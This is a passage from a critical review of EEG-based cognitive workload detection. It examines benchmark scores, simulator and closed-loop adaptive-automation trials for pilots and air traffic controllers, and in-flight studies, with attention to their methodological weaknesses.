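Workload makes up a small part of these benchmarks, so averages over dozens of tasks are weak evidence about it. The table shows results from Liu and colleagues for three methods trained from scratch and three foundation models with full fine-tuning. For EEGMat, a higher score is better and chance is 50%. The other dataset, SEED-VIG, contains EEG from 21 people in a driving simulator, and the task is to estimate how much their eyes were closed, on a scale from about 0 to 1. Its scores are errors, so lower is better.

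| Method | EEGMat, new people | EEGMat, known person | SEED-VIG error, new people | SEED-VIG error, known person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional methods | 67.4% | 95.6% | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| TSception | 74.1% | 89.1% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Conformer | 70.5% | 68.3% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Neuro-GPT (foundation model) | 72.6% | 71.2% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| BIOT (foundation model) | 70.8% | 86.1% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
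| LaBraM (foundation model) | 65.7% | 65.7% | 0.23 | 0.20 |

TSception, a small network without pretraining, scored best on new people in EEGMat. Neuro-GPT was the best of the foundation models, and three others scored 50%, no better than guessing. Distinguishing arithmetic from rest should be easier than distinguishing hard work from moderately hard work, so 74% probably overestimates how well a workload detector would do on new people.

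Lu and colleagues included a dataset with three workload levels, for which chance is 33%. With the pretrained networks frozen, the ten foundation models scored between 33% and 50% on new people, similar to the scores of the foundation models that Li and colleagues tested on the competition recordings. The dataset has only twelve people. The team trained on about 80% of them and tested on about 10%, so each of its three runs tested one or two people.

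The same models scored between 24% and 36% on new trials from people who were already in the training data. Trials from these people should be easier to classify than trials from new people, so this result casts some doubt on both sets of scores. One possible explanation is that people did few blocks at each level, in which case holding out whole blocks can push accuracy below chance, as the section on re-analyses showed.

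The same benchmark's results on SEED-VIG are better evidence that pretraining helps. Lu and colleagues divided vigilance into three levels, so chance was again 33%, and tested the models on new people. After full fine-tuning, the best foundation model, BrainOmni, scored 50.5%, while two networks trained from scratch scored 34%. But BrainOmni was still wrong about half the time, and three of the other foundation models scored no better than chance.

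Lu and colleagues also had frozen models estimate eye closure as a continuous value. The model with the highest correlation between estimated and true values, 0.56, had an R² of −0.30. A negative R² means that the estimates were further off than if the model had always given the average. The correlation can still be positive because it ignores errors of level and scale. If the estimates for a new driver rise and fall at the right times but are always too high, the correlation can be good while an alarm with a fixed threshold sounds constantly.

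Always predicting the average would give an error of about 0.25 in this test, so the lowest error that Liu and colleagues obtained on new drivers, 0.23, is only a small improvement. Training Conformer on 10% of the driver's own data, roughly twelve minutes, reduced the error to 0.14. Part of that gain could come from similarities between neighbouring moments of the same drive, but the result suggests that a short calibration may matter more than the choice of network. The practical value of these results is also limited because the label is based on eye closure, which a camera can measure directly.

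### Thirty people in a flight simulator

*Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs*, by Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev of Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft Research, tests foundation models on a task much closer to real work. Thirty people, most of them new to flying or virtual reality, sat on a moving chair in a virtual-reality flight simulator. They either approached a runway at a constant course and speed or held a level flight path, while wind, turbulence and poor visibility varied the difficulty. Each person was supposed to complete 90 trials of about two minutes over five consecutive days, but some missed sessions.

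Each trial has a continuous load score from the training system described earlier. Because the scores are not divided into classes, there is no chance accuracy for comparison. The team instead measured the correlation between estimated and true scores, which would be about zero if the estimates were guesses.

Dry electrodes built into the headset recorded the EEG. The team took 90 seconds from the middle of each trial, split them into overlapping 16-second windows, and ran these through one of two frozen foundation models, LaBraM or CBraMod. Because the headset changed during the three-year study, they averaged the features within nine regions of the scalp. For the main comparison, they trained on 11 people and tested on five others, who had used the most stable version of the equipment and completed all 90 trials.

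| EEG features | Simple linear output layer | Recurrent network (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|
| Power in five frequency bands | 0.147 | 0.299 |
| CBraMod | 0.030 | 0.115 |
| LaBraM | 0.281 | 0.201 |

Band power with a recurrent network, which processes the windows in order, had the highest correlation in the comparison, although the abstract reports that foundation models improved on the state of the art. With a linear layer, LaBraM, one of the foundation models, was much better than ordinary band power. LaBraM reached a correlation of 0.294 with a different way of summarising the windows, but this was the best of 36 combinations the team tried, so the figure probably includes some luck.

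Differences this small mean little with five test people. A correlation near 0.3 from 90 trials has a standard error of about 0.1, so the average over five people has a standard error of at least 0.04. The study's 20 rounds of testing do not change this, because they cover the same five people four times each. The gap between LaBraM and CBraMod is much larger, so the choice of foundation model can matter more than whether to use one. Adding training data from 14 people who used older versions of the headset improved both models, which suggests that a larger study would do better.

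Part of the correlation may reflect practice rather than moment-to-moment load. The average load score fell from 0.90 on the first day to 0.64 on the last, while blinks became longer. A model could therefore achieve some of the correlation just by detecting that a person was more relaxed, or that the headset sat differently, on later days. Comparing trials within each day would test for this.

Shama and colleagues found that LaBraM relied heavily on electrodes at the front of the head. They take this as a sign that the model detects activity related to mental control. But these electrodes also pick up blinks, and the preprocessing they describe filters the signal without removing blinks, so eye activity could also have contributed.

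### What a correlation of 0.3 allows

A correlation of 0.3 means that a linear relationship with the EEG estimate accounts for about 9% (0.3²) of the variation in the load score. Even after correcting for the person's level and scale, using the estimate would make the typical error only about 5% smaller than always predicting the average score.

The result is also modest when expressed as a classification. Suppose true and estimated scores follow bell curves and the system labels the upper half of each "high". With a correlation r, the labels agree on a share ½ + arcsin(r)/π of trials. For r = 0.3 this is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

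The extremes matter more for a safety system. If it flagged the tenth of trials with the highest estimates, about 22% of them would truly be in the top tenth for load. That is about twice as many as random flagging would find, but almost four in five alarms would be wrong, and the system would miss the same share of the trials with the highest load. Such a detector could help compare training programmes across many trainees or slowly adjust the difficulty of lessons, but it could not reliably identify the minute in which a particular pilot needs help.

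### Transfer between tasks

A cross-subject test usually keeps the task the same. *FOCUS*, for example, tests the puzzles, arithmetic and game separately and then pools them. In the pooled test, the classifier has already been trained on other people doing all three tasks. Testing it on a new task would mean training on two of the tasks and testing on the third. Scores would probably fall, because the game, unlike the puzzles, requires players to watch moving objects and time their responses.

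Boring and colleagues found that some EEG correlates of cognitive load were shared between tasks and others were specific to one. A classifier trained on a single task cannot distinguish the two kinds. If hard arithmetic raises frontal theta and also makes people stare at one spot, the classifier may use both signs, although only the first would carry over to monitoring radar. Training on several different tasks should favour the shared signs, just as training on several days favours stable ones.

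Pušica and colleagues (2025) reported that accuracy dropped when people did several tasks at once. This may be because a classifier trained on single tasks relies on measures that work less well under multitasking. In the simulated ground vehicle experiment by Matthews and colleagues, the measures that best distinguished the single tasks were worse at showing when a person was doing both. Pilots and controllers do several tasks at once for much of the day, so this problem would often affect a detector trained only on the n-back.

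Labels do not transfer easily between tasks either. *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* rescales the NASA-TLX ratings from several datasets to make them comparable, while preserving the relative spacing between ratings. If researchers rescale each dataset separately, for example by setting its lowest rating to 0 and its highest to 1, a high score means only that the work was demanding by the standards of that task. The hardest part of an easy computer game then gets the same label as the hardest part of a demanding surveillance job. A detector trained on these labels could learn to rank moments within a task without learning when anyone is overloaded.

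### Wearable sensors, eyes and heart

Comparing scores across the studies of new users does not show how much a wearable headset reduces accuracy, because the studies differ in more than their sensors. The competition used 64 gel electrodes in a laboratory and Shama and colleagues used up to 32 dry ones, but the two also differed in task, label and training data. A fair comparison would record the same people with both kinds of equipment during the same work.

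Electrode position may matter as much as the number of electrodes. The recordings in *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* come from the Emotiv EPOC, a wireless headset with 14 electrodes, none on the midline of the head. In the A320 experiment, theta power distinguished workload levels better at the front midline electrode than at the electrodes on either side of it. A headset without an electrode there could miss much of the theta effect, although a classifier that combines several electrodes may recover part of it. The five-electrode Emotiv Insight, used in one of the surveillance datasets, has an electrode at the parietal midline but none at the front midline.

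Lu and colleagues set the signals from randomly chosen electrodes to zero. Accuracy on most tasks fell gradually as they zeroed more electrodes, and most foundation models were close to chance with 60% or 80% zeroed. Chen and colleagues instead kept only the electrodes most relevant to each task, and found that models designed to accept any electrode layout generally did better than those that need a fixed one. The second test is closer to the case of a small headset, whose developers can choose electrode positions in advance, while the first resembles electrodes coming loose during a shift. Neither test includes the extra noise from dry contacts and movement.

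The Emotiv recordings also include heart activity, skin conductance, breathing and blood oxygen from the same eleven people, with the same number of samples for each. Researchers can therefore compare EEG with the other sensors on new users without changing the task or the labels. But the samples last only 10 seconds, which favours EEG. Many EEG rhythms repeat dozens of times in that period, while the heart beats about 12 times and a person takes two or three breaths. A fair test of heart signals would need longer samples and a resting baseline from each new user to correct for differences in heart rate.

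## Simulator trials in which the detector controls the automation

In a closed loop, the detector's output changes the task of the person wearing the sensors, which it did not do in the tests described so far. The detector's errors and delays therefore affect the person's work. Few groups have tried this with people at the controls. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload Adaptive* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found seven such trials among 75 studies. These trials can show whether an adaptive system improves people's work, but most cannot show whether the detector caused the improvement.

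### How the loop works

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical loop, built for air traffic controllers. The software measures frontal theta and parietal alpha power in two-second epochs, starting a new epoch every eighth of a second. A classifier calibrated for each controller converts each epoch into a workload score. The system averages the scores over the last 30 seconds and compares the result with that controller's threshold. The radar display switches to a simplified version when the average rises above the threshold and switches back when it falls below.

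The team worked with controllers and human-factors specialists to choose a 30-second averaging window, as a compromise between a steady display and prompt help. The average threshold was 0.48. If a controller's score jumped from 0 to 1, the 30-second average would cross that threshold after about 14 seconds. If the score jumped only to 0.6, it would take 24 seconds.

Averaging does not prevent rapid switching when the score hovers near the threshold. The automation can also cause switching by itself, because it lowers the workload, which lowers the score and turns the automation off, and the workload then rises again. Designers can address this as thermostats do, with separate thresholds for switching on and off (hysteresis) and a minimum time before each change.

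CODA, a European project developing an adaptive assistant for air traffic controllers, uses both. Its rules appear in a design paper by Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. The software rates traffic, task load and the controller's need for support as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future, and takes a weighted average of the two times. With equal weights, medium traffic now and high traffic soon give 2.5. The highest of the three averages determines the mode:

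- In Manual mode, the assistant only monitors and informs.
- In Proactive-Light mode, it offers to take over a task and waits for approval.
- In Proactive-Strong mode, it starts taking over tasks, and the controller can veto this.

The assistant can enter Proactive-Strong, its strongest mode, only when the physiological detector provides a sufficiently confident estimate of the controller's mental state, but the formula does not require that estimate to indicate overload. Heavy traffic can therefore trigger the mode even when the detector's confident estimate is that the controller needs no support. A false reading of high need could also trigger it in light traffic, although elsewhere the paper describes mental state as supporting a change only when traffic or task load is also high. The design limits the harm from such errors by never giving the assistant conflict resolution or any other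 task that keeps aircraft apart.

### Would the same help have worked at any time?

Most trials compare adaptive help with no help at all. If performance improves, the detector may have triggered the help at the right moments, or the help may be useful at any moment.

Suppose a controller makes ten small errors a minute when overloaded and four otherwise, and help reduces these rates to six and three. A session contains ten minutes of each state, and the help is on for ten minutes in total.

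| When the help is on | Errors in 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| Never | 140 |
| Ten minutes chosen at random | 115 |
| Chosen by a detector with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity | 107.5 |
| Chosen by a perfect detector | 100 |

A detector that guesses would reduce errors by 18%, which could pass for success in a trial that compared it only with no help. The 75% detector prevents 32.5 errors, but its detection accounts for only 7.5 of them. To separate the effect of detection from the effect of the help itself, a trial needs a matched-help control, in which people get the same amount of help on some other basis.

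Researchers can match the help in several ways, each of which tests something different. Help at random times tests whether timing matters. In a "yoked" control, each participant gets the switches that another participant's signals produced, so the number and length of the switches also match. Help triggered by the number of aircraft tests whether the physiological sensors add anything to information the control room already has, which is the comparison that matters most to a buyer.

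A trial with a matched control needs more participants because the effect it measures is smaller. In the example, the effect of detection is less than a quarter of the total effect. If scores vary equally in both comparisons, finding it with the same reliability would take about 19 times as many participants, or more than 200 people instead of 12.

Poor detection is also hard to notice while the detector controls the automation. In an ordinary test, researchers can compare the detector's output with the difficulty of the task, but here successful help makes the task easier. A low reading during heavy traffic could therefore mean that the detector missed high workload or that the help is working. Users can also hide detection errors by coping without help when the detector misses an overload and by ignoring help they do not need.

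### NASA's engagement index

Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA found a way to test a detector while it controls the automation, without knowing the operator's true state. In *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (1995), they let EEG signals change the mix of manual and automatic work in the MATB and compared several candidate indices of engagement. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues report in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (2019) that the system computed these indices over the last 40 seconds and updated them every two seconds.

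Under negative feedback, the system gave the person more manual work when engagement was low, which should raise engagement, and turned the automation back on when engagement was high. Positive feedback reversed the rule, so a disengaged person got even less to do. If an index responds to the work, the loop should be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback. If the index is only noise, reversing the rule should make no difference. The ratio of beta to alpha plus theta, now known as the engagement index, showed the clearest contrast between the two conditions.

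The test shows that the index responds to the change between manual and automatic work, but not that it responds to engagement, because manual tracking also involves steady hand movements, which change the EEG and add muscle activity. Pope and colleagues used the feedback test to choose an index and did not measure whether the loop improved people's performance.

Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2003), a later team that included Pope, used a control that most trials lack. In *Effects of a Psychophysiological System for Adaptive Automation on Performance, Workload, and the Event-Related Potential P300 Component*, they divided participants into three groups. In the first, each person's own engagement index switched the tracking task between manual and automatic. The second was a yoked control, and in the third the switches followed a random pattern. Participants tracked better and had lower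 workload when their own EEG controlled the switches.

This experiment is the best evidence here that using brain signals to time help can matter, but it used a laboratory task. Badly timed switches may also do harm, so part of the advantage could come from disruption in the two control groups. A fourth group with no switches would help to separate the benefit of good timing from the harm of bad timing. The experiment also does not show whether a simple rule based on tracking errors would have done as well.

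### Drone operators

Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory used a task closer to a real job, a simulated drone mission, in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007). They trained a neural network on each operator's physiological signals and used it to trigger help when workload was high. Operators performed better with this help than without any, but that gain includes the effect of the help itself as well as the effect of its timing.

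Newer trials have the same difficulty. Das and colleagues describe a driving simulator study by Luo and colleagues in which 24 people shared the steering with an automated system that adjusted its steering force according to the driver's gaze and steering effort. Drivers kept to their lane better and had a lower workload than with a non-adaptive version. But an adaptive system can differ from a fixed one in how much it helps as well as when it helps. Gaze on the road is also useful information for a steering system even if it doesn't indicate workload.

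### Student controllers in Toulouse

Aricò and colleagues tested their loop on twelve students finishing a three-year course in air traffic control. Each student first did three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic to calibrate the classifier. They then worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive display and one without, in varied order. Each scenario began with five easy minutes, became busier over the next five, and ended with five hard minutes.

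When the workload score was high, the display hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector and showed only critical alerts. It also highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking on the radio and drew collision warnings as a shrinking box instead of a blinking label.

The help came on more often in the hard period than in the easy one (p = 0.04). With it, students were quicker at seven interface operations, such as handing an aircraft to the next sector (p = 0.045). Their NASA-TLX ratings were lower, but not significantly (p = 0.068). In the hard period, the EEG workload score was lower with the adaptive display than without it (p = 0.04).

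The trial had no control condition that gave participants the same amount of help without using the detector. A radar screen with fewer irrelevant aircraft may be quicker to use at any time, but the trial had no condition in which the simplified display was always on. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent help could make the workload too low, which is plausible, but the trial did not test it. A rule based on the number of aircraft, or even a timer set to ten minutes, could have switched the display on for the hard period without EEG.

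The higher number of activations in the hard period is weak evidence of detection, because that period always came last. A score that drifted upwards as the students tired would have produced the same pattern. The classifier averaged 75% accuracy in calibration, but the team measured this by ten-fold cross-validation on heavily overlapping epochs from one easy and one hard block. As the section on re-analyses explained, that method can give high scores to a classifier that only recognises which block an epoch came from.

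The performance measure is also narrow. The students completed menu operations faster, which is useful but is not evidence that they kept aircraft further apart or missed fewer conflicts.

Aricò and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Abbass and colleagues that combined EEG with traffic indicators. Four experts managed simulated traffic for 50 minutes. They rated their own performance higher with the adaptive system, but the difference was not significant.

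### MINIMA: handing work back to controllers

Automation can also leave controllers with too little to do. In the European project MINIMA, Di Flumeri and colleagues built a loop that reduces automation when vigilance falls, to give the controller more to do. This is the opposite of the response in Toulouse. A system that handled both overload and low vigilance would therefore have to tell them apart, even though frontal theta can rise in either.

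Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute scenario. In one scenario, the automation stayed at its highest level and the controllers intervened only to prevent conflicts. In the other, the system checked the EEG vigilance score every five minutes. If the score had been mostly low, the controllers had to manage part of the traffic by hand, and if it had been high, the automation took over again.

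| Measure | Fixed high automation | Adaptive automation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average EEG vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.0023 |
| Time classified as low vigilance | 60% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Fall in score from the first to the last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% | not tested |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.034 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38 | 43 | not significant |

The two strongest results use the same EEG score that triggered the changes, and that score may not measure vigilance well. The team calibrated it by having the controllers watch automated traffic for 15 minutes, then labelling the first five minutes "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance". Because each state had only one block and the order never changed, the classifier may have learned to distinguish early from late in the recording. Elapsed time alone cannot explain the results, because the score fell less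 in the adaptive scenario, which lasted just as long. But that scenario also involved more manual work, which would raise the score if it responded to hand and eye movements.

The eye-tracking results are not much firmer. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive scenario (p = 0.045), which suggests better attention. But the system used eye tracking live only in that scenario, where it could draw attention to aircraft the controller had not monitored, and these cues could lead to an earlier first look even if vigilance did not change. The team had planned to treat more fixations per second as a sign of higher vigilance, but after finding fewer in the adaptive scenario, it interpreted the result as more careful looking. Either interpretation is possible, so the fixation rate does not show whether vigilance improved.

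Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a scenario with randomly triggered changes, which they expect would also have slowed the decline in vigilance, though less effectively. The system made only one decision every five minutes, which is too slow to catch a short lapse, so a fixed schedule of alternating manual and automatic work might keep controllers just as alert without any sensors.

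The trial has no performance results, because controllers who only supervise take too few actions to measure. Four of the researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company that develops such EEG methods.

### A flight trainer with a stuck detector

*Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a detector can fail without anyone in the cockpit noticing. Fifteen Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots, half of them with 35 flying hours or fewer, flew two-minute exercises in a virtual-reality simulator at five levels of difficulty, from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon.

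Each condition had five exercises. In the adaptive condition, pilots started at level 3. After each exercise, a classifier labelled their workload "high" or "low" from the EEG, and the next exercise was one level easier or harder. In the comparison condition, difficulty rose from level 1 to level 5.

Flight performance, workload, engagement and simulator sickness did not differ significantly between the conditions. With 15 pilots, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but the classifier's outputs suggest a more basic problem, because for five pilots they never changed, whatever the difficulty or condition. A constant "low" output produces adaptive difficulty levels of 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and a constant "high" output produces 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Either sequence could be mistaken for a training plan. In the interviews, none of the pilots had noticed that the system was adapting to their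 workload, and five had not noticed that the order of difficulty differed.

The classifier had reached 78% accuracy in development, on data from six other pilots. Van Weelden and colleagues then applied it to new people without calibration, and to a different source of workload. In the development data, high workload meant listening to an n-back task while flying, whereas in the trainer it came from poor visibility and failed instruments. They suggest that the classifier may have learned to recognise listening or multitasking instead of workload in general.

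After the researchers explained the difference, ten of the 15 pilots preferred the adaptive version. One pilot liked not knowing what would come next, but a random order would also be unpredictable. Another said the adaptation was recognisable in hindsight, because the exercises had started hard, become easier and then harder again. Because the pilots had already heard the explanation, their preferences partly reflect how much they liked the idea of a personalised trainer. Van Weelden and colleagues therefore recommend a sham-adaptive control, in which the difficulty changes as if it followed the pilot's brain signals but actually follows a fixed or random sequence.

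### CODA's first results

CODA has produced results as well as a design, but they come from four controllers. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) summarises a simulation held in Madrid in March 2025. The controllers handled steadily increasing traffic, decreasing traffic, and traffic with two sudden peaks. For technical reasons, the prototype allocated whole flights between the controller and an AI assistant, so the trial did not test the design paper's task-by-task rules. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the higher level, the system assigned flights itself and the controller could take them back.

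Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the flights the AI was managing. The monitoring would continue after training, adding back some of the work the AI was meant to remove.

CODA's announcement of its final report instead lists workload among the improvements, along with stress and fatigue. The presentation's finding of no significant change is safer to rely on because it is more specific, but four participants are too few to settle whether workload changed.

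The presentation does not name the comparison condition, so the reduction in conflicts cannot be attributed to the mental-state detector. Traffic and task forecasts also drove the system, and an assistant that takes over flights at busy times might reduce conflicts using only those forecasts. Bonelli describes EEG monitoring of all the mental states as reliable but gives no error rates. The forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, while those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little to show when the system should act.

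### Acceptance and surprise

The four CODA controllers found the allocation of flights logical and efficient, but thought the interface could still improve. In three earlier workshops held to develop the interface, en-route controllers had wanted to see what the assistant was doing and keep their authority, without having to monitor another display. The resulting design announces every change of mode with a short reason, such as high predicted traffic. It also shows which flight is affected, what will happen if the controller does nothing, and how to refuse. Veyrié and colleagues present this as a set of design requirements and do not claim that it has improved understanding or trust.

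The controllers in MINIMA were unlikely to be surprised by changes in automation, because the experimenters had changed the level by hand during a 45-minute training session, partly to familiarise them with the system and partly to build their trust in it. In Toulouse the changes affected only the display, and the students kept all their tasks. Neither study reports how people reacted at the moment of a switch, or what happened after a mistaken one.

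A switch is riskier when it moves responsibility for an aircraft. A controller who has just planned a descent may not realise that the assistant is now responsible for the flight, or may discover in the middle of a conflict that the flight is theirs again. CODA's design leaves the controller responsible for any flight in a detected or suspected conflict and gives them a short time to veto a switch. But an overloaded controller may not read the notice in time, so the veto offers the least protection in the situation the strongest mode is meant for.

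## Measurements in real aircraft

Researchers have recorded pilots' brain waves in flight since the late 1950s, according to *Electro-Encephalography and Electro-Oculography in Aeronautics*, a review of work from 2010 to 2020. Most flight studies compare averages, such as heart rate at take-off and in cruise. Few have tested a classifier, and even fewer have run one during the flight.

### Military crews and early flight studies

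Glenn Wilson, whose drone experiment appears in the previous section, was recording physiological signals from US Air Force crews in flight by the 1980s. In *Psychophysiological Measures of Cognitive Workload in Laboratory and Flight*, Wilson and Badeau report that higher workload generally came with a faster heartbeat, fewer blinks and smaller evoked potentials, the brain's brief electrical responses to a sound or flash. They also caution against applying laboratory findings directly to flight.

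The 1998 flight study *A Comparison of Heart-Rate, Eye Activity, EEG and Subjective Measures* found that pilots' hearts beat fastest during take-off and landing and at an intermediate rate during instrument flight, but heart rate did not indicate why a segment was demanding. Eye activity changed only with visual demands. EEG theta power rose in segments that required mental calculation. The pilots' own ratings showed few statistically significant differences between segments, so they provide little evidence that the heart was responding to mental work.

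Samples in this field can be very small. Several of the classifier results in a NATO table come from samples of two people, which is too few to tell how well a method would work on other people.

### Flight phase and workload

Wilson's group also used heartbeats and blinks to identify which segment of a flight F-4 fighter crews were in. Identifying the segment differs from detecting workload, although many studies treat the two as the same. Wang and colleagues found that most of the heart-rate studies in their review used flight segments as workload levels, counting take-off and landing as demanding, instead of setting up separate workload conditions.

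Take-off differs from cruise in much more than mental load. The engine is louder, the aircraft shakes and accelerates, the pilot moves and talks more, and the danger is greater. A classifier trained to separate the two phases can use any of these differences.

Suppose a pilot's heart beats 70 times a minute in quiet cruise. Noise, movement and excitement at take-off add 15 beats, and heavy mental work adds 5 in any phase. A busy take-off then gives 90, so a classifier trained on take-off and cruise puts its threshold at 80 and labels both phases correctly. If equipment fails in cruise and the pilot has to think as hard as at take-off, the heart rate is 75, and the classifier labels the workload "low". If the pilot sits through a take-off while a colleague does the work, the heart rate is 85, and the classifier labels the workload "high". The detector would miss unexpected overload in cruise,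 when a warning would be most useful because nobody could have predicted the overload from the flight plan.

Researchers can avoid the problem by varying the mental load within one phase, for instance by giving easy and hard tasks during level flight. They can also train a second classifier on cabin noise and acceleration alone and compare its accuracy with the EEG classifier's, as suggested for eye movements in the section on re-analyses.

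The expected rise in heart rate at take-off does not occur in every pilot. Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, put wrist sensors on four student pilots during training flights. At take-off, heart rate was mostly above baseline in two of them, slightly more often above than below it in the third, and mostly below it in the fourth. During landing, which the 1998 study associated with a faster heartbeat, two pilots' heart rates were below baseline nearly all the time. Four people on different kinds of flight are not enough to overturn the average result, but a detector that relied on it would have misread some of them.

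### Six dry electrodes in a light aircraft

In *Monitoring Pilot's Mental Workload Using ERPs and Spectral Power*, Dehais, Duprès and colleagues (2019) had each pilot go through the same airfield circuit twice to avoid comparing different phases of flight. The 22 pilots, who had an average of 40 flying hours, flew in a DR400, a four-seat light aircraft, and wore a headset with six dry (gel-free) electrodes. In the first circuit, an instructor flew and the pilot monitored the flight ("low load"). In the second, the pilot flew under the instructor's supervision ("high load"). Each circuit lasted a little over eight minutes.

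The pilots also heard a series of tones, a quarter of them at a slightly higher pitch. An unusual sound normally produces a P300, a positive voltage that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds later. When the team averaged many responses, the P300 to the higher tones was smaller at three of the six electrodes while the pilots were flying, as would be expected if flying left less attention for the tones. But a classifier that used the responses to single tones scored 50.4%, where chance was 50%. A jolt can distort the response to a single tone, and averaging over many tones largely removes that distortion.

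A classifier using power in the ordinary frequency bands worked better, reaching 70.8% accuracy on two-second epochs, with 70.6% sensitivity and 71% specificity. Parietal alpha was lower while the pilots flew, as expected from laboratory studies. The team did not find the expected rise in frontal theta, and theta at the back of the head fell.

It is unclear how much of the 70.8% accuracy reflects workload. The team fitted the classifier after the flights and tested it by five-fold cross-validation on epochs from the same two circuits. Each condition was one continuous block and the low-load circuit always came first, so the classifier could have scored well by detecting differences between the blocks that were unrelated to workload. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order, but argue that the flights were too short to cause fatigue and that the first circuit showed the EEG signs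 of lower arousal. This answers the concern about fatigue, but dry electrodes can also shift during a flight, which can change the signal even if the pilot's state stays the same.

Flying also requires hand, foot and head movements that monitoring does not. The most informative frequencies for the classifier were between 1 and 4 cycles per second, where blinks and slow head movements produce strong signals. The team's cleaning software repairs short, large disturbances, but smaller ones may remain.

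Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the recordings from the same flights in *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* and reached a higher average of 84.6%, with individual pilots between 60% and 98%. They excluded one more pilot because of poor signals and added statistics such as the maximum and variance of the voltage to the usual band powers. About half of the features their software selected were these added statistics, which may carry information about the brain but also respond directly to movement and loose electrodes. Some of the 14-point gain could therefore come from better detection of who was handling the controls.

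Haseeb and colleagues compared 15 classifiers and several feature sets by nine-fold cross-validation, then reported the cross-validated score of the combination they preferred. They concede that this score does not show how well the method would work on unseen data, and they plan to test it on new flights.

### A detector that ran during the flight

*In silico vs. Over the Clouds* (Gateau, Ayaz and Dehais, 2018) trained a classifier in the air and then used it live in the same flight. It used fNIRS, the optical method from the A320 study, instead of EEG, with a headband over the pilot's forehead. Fourteen pilots flew the DR400, and another 14 did the same task in a simulator. The team discarded two recordings from each group.

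The pilots listened to recorded air traffic instructions and repeated them back. In an easy instruction, the numbers all began with the same two digits, such as speed 140, heading 140 and altitude 1,400. In a hard one, they were all different, such as speed 172, heading 238 and altitude 6,400. Easy and hard instructions came in random order while the pilot flew straight and level at 2,500 feet, so a classifier could not tell them apart by flight phase or elapsed time. This makes the design the most convincing of the in-flight classifier studies described here.

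The software used each pilot's first ten instructions to train a classifier, which took less than a second, and then labelled the next ten without further training. Its average accuracy was 78.3% in the aircraft and 76.7% in the simulator. The difference was not significant, but with 12 pilots in each group, the results are compatible with anything from flight lowering accuracy by about 10 points to raising it by about 14. The equipment also differed, with the wireless headband in the aircraft measuring at four points and the simulator version at 16.

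In the aircraft, the classifier labelled 94 of 120 test instructions correctly, far more than expected from guessing. The evidence for any single pilot is weak, because guessing would get at least eight out of ten right about one time in 18. Gateau and colleagues state that 17 of the 24 pilots in the two groups scored above 75%, but their tables list only 14.

The classifier also had an easier task than a working detector would. It analysed the 30 seconds after the known start of each instruction, whereas real overload has no marked starting point. Differences in speech may have helped it tell hard instructions from easy ones too. The pilots made all their errors on hard instructions, and someone who has forgotten a number may pause or say less. Talking changes breathing, which can affect the blood flow that fNIRS measures.

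The pilots in the aircraft averaged 8.3 errors on the hard instructions, compared with 5.3 in the simulator, and showed a larger rise in oxygenated haemoglobin in one part of the forehead. Gateau and colleagues conclude that real flight was more demanding. This is plausible, since a pilot in the air also has to watch for other aircraft. But inexperience could explain some of the difference, because the aircraft group averaged 44 flying hours and the simulator group 80.

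### Three workload levels from manoeuvres

The highest accuracy comes from a study in which the manoeuvre determined the workload label. For *Using machine learning methods and EEG to discriminate aircraft pilot cognitive workload* (2023), Taheri Gorji, Wilson and colleagues recorded EEG from ten student pilots who already held commercial licences. They used 20 electrodes and recorded each pilot for about 1.3 hours in a Piper Archer or Cessna 172. Taxiing and straight-and-level flight counted as low workload, certain turns and the top of the climb as medium, and steep turns and missed approaches as high. A panel of 24 aviation teachers and managers rated the manoeuvres independently to confirm the classification.

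The team summarised two minutes of each manoeuvre with 228 features and selected 15 of them. The classifier was 91.7% accurate with one selection method and 68.3% accurate with another. Chance would be 33% if the three workload levels were equally common. Six manoeuvres by ten pilots would make 60 examples, and the two accuracies match 55 and 41 correct out of 60. If the dataset was that size, it had almost four times as many features as examples before selection.

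The paper gives a single list of 15 features for each method, which suggests that the team chose them from all the data before dividing it into training and test sets. Choosing features this way lets information from the test data into the classifier (see the section on re-analyses). The team also picked the number of features that gave the highest accuracy.

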